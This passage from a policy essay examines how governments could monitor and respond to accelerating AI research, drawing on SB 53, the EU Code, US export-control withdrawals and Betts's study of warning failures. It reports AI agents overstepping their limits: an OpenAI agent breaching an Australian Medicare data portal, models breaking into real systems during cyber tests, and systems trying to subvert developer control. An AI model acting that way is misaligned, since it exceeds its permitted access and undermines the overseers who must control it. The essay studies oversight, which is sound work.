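Toner and colleagues reported in January that outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases for information about automated research. The new transparency laws did not focus on automated research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments confidentially collect four figures: how companies divide their computing power, what share of research spending goes to equipment, how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert their developers' control.

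California could collect these figures through reports it already requires. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the state can keep these summaries out of its public records. The law does not specify which measurements the summaries should contain. Adding Chan and colleagues' four figures would be a modest change, but the office would need staff who could interpret them. It would also need a rule for passing them to federal officials, since California can't set export controls or direct intelligence agencies.

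SB 53 also requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. This seems to make voluntary thresholds only partly binding, because a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic also keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy would not automatically break the law.

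The EU's Code comes closest to requiring a signpost. Companies must define levels of risk and, where possible, estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level already reached. Regulators could compare these forecasts with what happens, and a company whose models repeatedly arrived early would deserve closer attention. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. It is less clear whether those powers apply to models still in testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think these models fall under an exemption for research, which is where a secret acceleration would happen.

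An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the federal arrangement. The June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Up to 30 days of access before release would let testers find dangerous skills before the public does, but a company that had used a model internally for three months before release would have had two months of research from it when testing began.

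In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require an agreed measure of growth. Public scores could take more than a year to show that a company was exceeding the limit by a quarter, so evaluators inside the company would have to supply most of the evidence. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a company moving at twice the old pace would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years.

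### Three responses in 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic limited the model to selected partners because it was skilled at attacking software. This let the partners find and fix flaws first. Anthropic also published a full system card, and Dora, in *Claude Mythos Preview Safety Reports*, could not remember the last time a developer had done this for a model it had decided not to release. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company restricted the model on its own judgment.

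The restriction gave defenders outside the programme little extra time. The public got a comparable closed model, GPT-5.5, 16 days later, and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August ended developers' control over models of roughly this strength.

The second response came from the US government. On 12 June, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's article adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that the result works like a licensing system.

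This shows that a government can act within days when it already has a suitable legal power. It doesn't show that the government acted on a good signal, because companies could not look up in advance which test result would lead to a withdrawal or what would end one. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, developers can't prepare for the next intervention, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is responding to danger or politics.

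In the third case, the government lacked the information it needed. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most from May or June. A planner counting such incidents in July would have missed many that had already happened.

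Existing reporting deadlines might not have closed this gap. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain kinds of deception by a model. A breach with minor effects probably falls outside it. An SB 53 report would go to California, and a report under the EU's Code would go to Brussels. Neither rule guarantees that a company tells the country whose system its agent entered. A duty to notify the victim's government within a few days would have helped Australia more than a better test of the agent's skills.

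### Why warnings often fail at the response

In the Medicare case, information reached the responsible government late. Leaders can also receive a warning and fail to act on it, a problem the political scientist Richard Betts studied in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that in famous intelligence failures, the most important mistakes usually came from decision-makers, sometimes from analysts, and seldom from the people who collected information.

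Before the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, for example, Israel saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering, but its analysts thought war unlikely. Israel had partly mobilized after a similar alarm in May, and no attack had come. That false alarm made the October signal easier to dismiss, and Israel delayed full mobilization until the day of the attack. Leaders may also hesitate because the response is dangerous. Stalin received many warnings of a German invasion in 1941, but feared that visible preparations would provoke one.

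Both problems could arise with AI. If a government announced an emergency each time the ECI rose above its trend, officials would soon ignore the announcements. An emergency national project might also persuade a rival to start one, so leaders would have a reason to wait for better evidence. Some would wait because they didn't believe the evidence they had. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the national security community had "a visceral belief gap" rather than an information gap. Their paper recommends giving decision-makers direct experience with AI systems, which would probably do more to close that gap than showing them more charts.

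Betts's argument also implies that better indicators can help only so much, because more sensitive monitoring produces extra false alarms, which make leaders slower to respond. His cases involve attacks by enemies who were trying to deceive, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI warnings would fail. But they do suggest that tests of a monitoring system should include the officials who would act on its warnings. An exercise could give these officials ambiguous data about a fast takeoff and record how long they took to decide, who had to approve the response and which legal power they used.

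### Fixed triggers or judgment at the time

Fixing a trigger in advance avoids some of these delays, because officials settle the response before time is short. Outsiders can also trust a commitment to act on a fixed trigger more easily, because they can see when someone fails to keep it. This matters for a company under commercial pressure, and for a rival government that would slow down only if it trusted the other side to do the same.

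Triggers also motivate people to prepare. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite that made Anthropic's policy more flexible, credits the earlier version with making the company's models harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. That work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate.

Karnofsky supports the rewrite because he thinks many commitments set the wrong goals. The old policy's next security standards seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. The distant goal left staff choosing between long shots and ordinary improvements, and didn't push them to work harder. Strict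 rules can also lead people to satisfy the wording of a safeguard while neglecting its purpose.

There may also be no clear threshold at which evidence shows danger. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a grey zone. He thinks that if a company stopped work on entering it, others would probably think the company was raising a false alarm.

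The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Once models had mastered the tests, it became very hard to judge whether they had crossed the threshold for entry-level research, and Anthropic had no threshold for the most urgent danger in April. It handled that danger reasonably well by using judgment. Anthropic also used judgment when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from very low to low, after models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. A rule written in 2025 might not have counted those incidents.

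But discretion also let Anthropic redefine its research threshold twice in the months before meeting it. The changes may have been honest improvements, and the July version still caught the acceleration in November, but outsiders can't easily tell an honest improvement from a convenient change. Reviewing the August risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects developers to change or ignore a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honor thresholds that seem not to matter.

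A number such as 2 also leads to arguments over small differences. Much might depend on whether a figure like the 1.97 METR calculated for Anthropic counts as a doubling. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions would only have to choose a slightly lower estimate from the reasonable range.

Several smaller triggers would reduce that temptation. A government could, for example, attach these steps to the best outside estimate of how much faster a company is progressing than before:

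| Estimated pace | Response |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | The company sends monthly figures in confidence |
| 1.6 times | Government evaluators get access to its internal models |
| 2 times | A named official decides within 14 days whether to restrict internal use of the newest model |

METR's October range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3, so the first step would have applied at any value in that range. Officials could have started collecting better data without settling whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2. The numbers here are only an illustration, and a real scheme would need other triggers for the lead, diffusion and cyberattacks. It would also need a set date each year when people, preferably from outside the companies, replace the tests that models have mastered.

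The last step leaves the high-stakes decision to an official's judgment but sets a deadline. To guard against the failure Betts describes, a restriction could start automatically on the fifteenth day and last for 30 days unless the official rejects it in writing. An official who thought the alarm was false could still stop the restriction, but would have to give reasons that a legislature could later examine.
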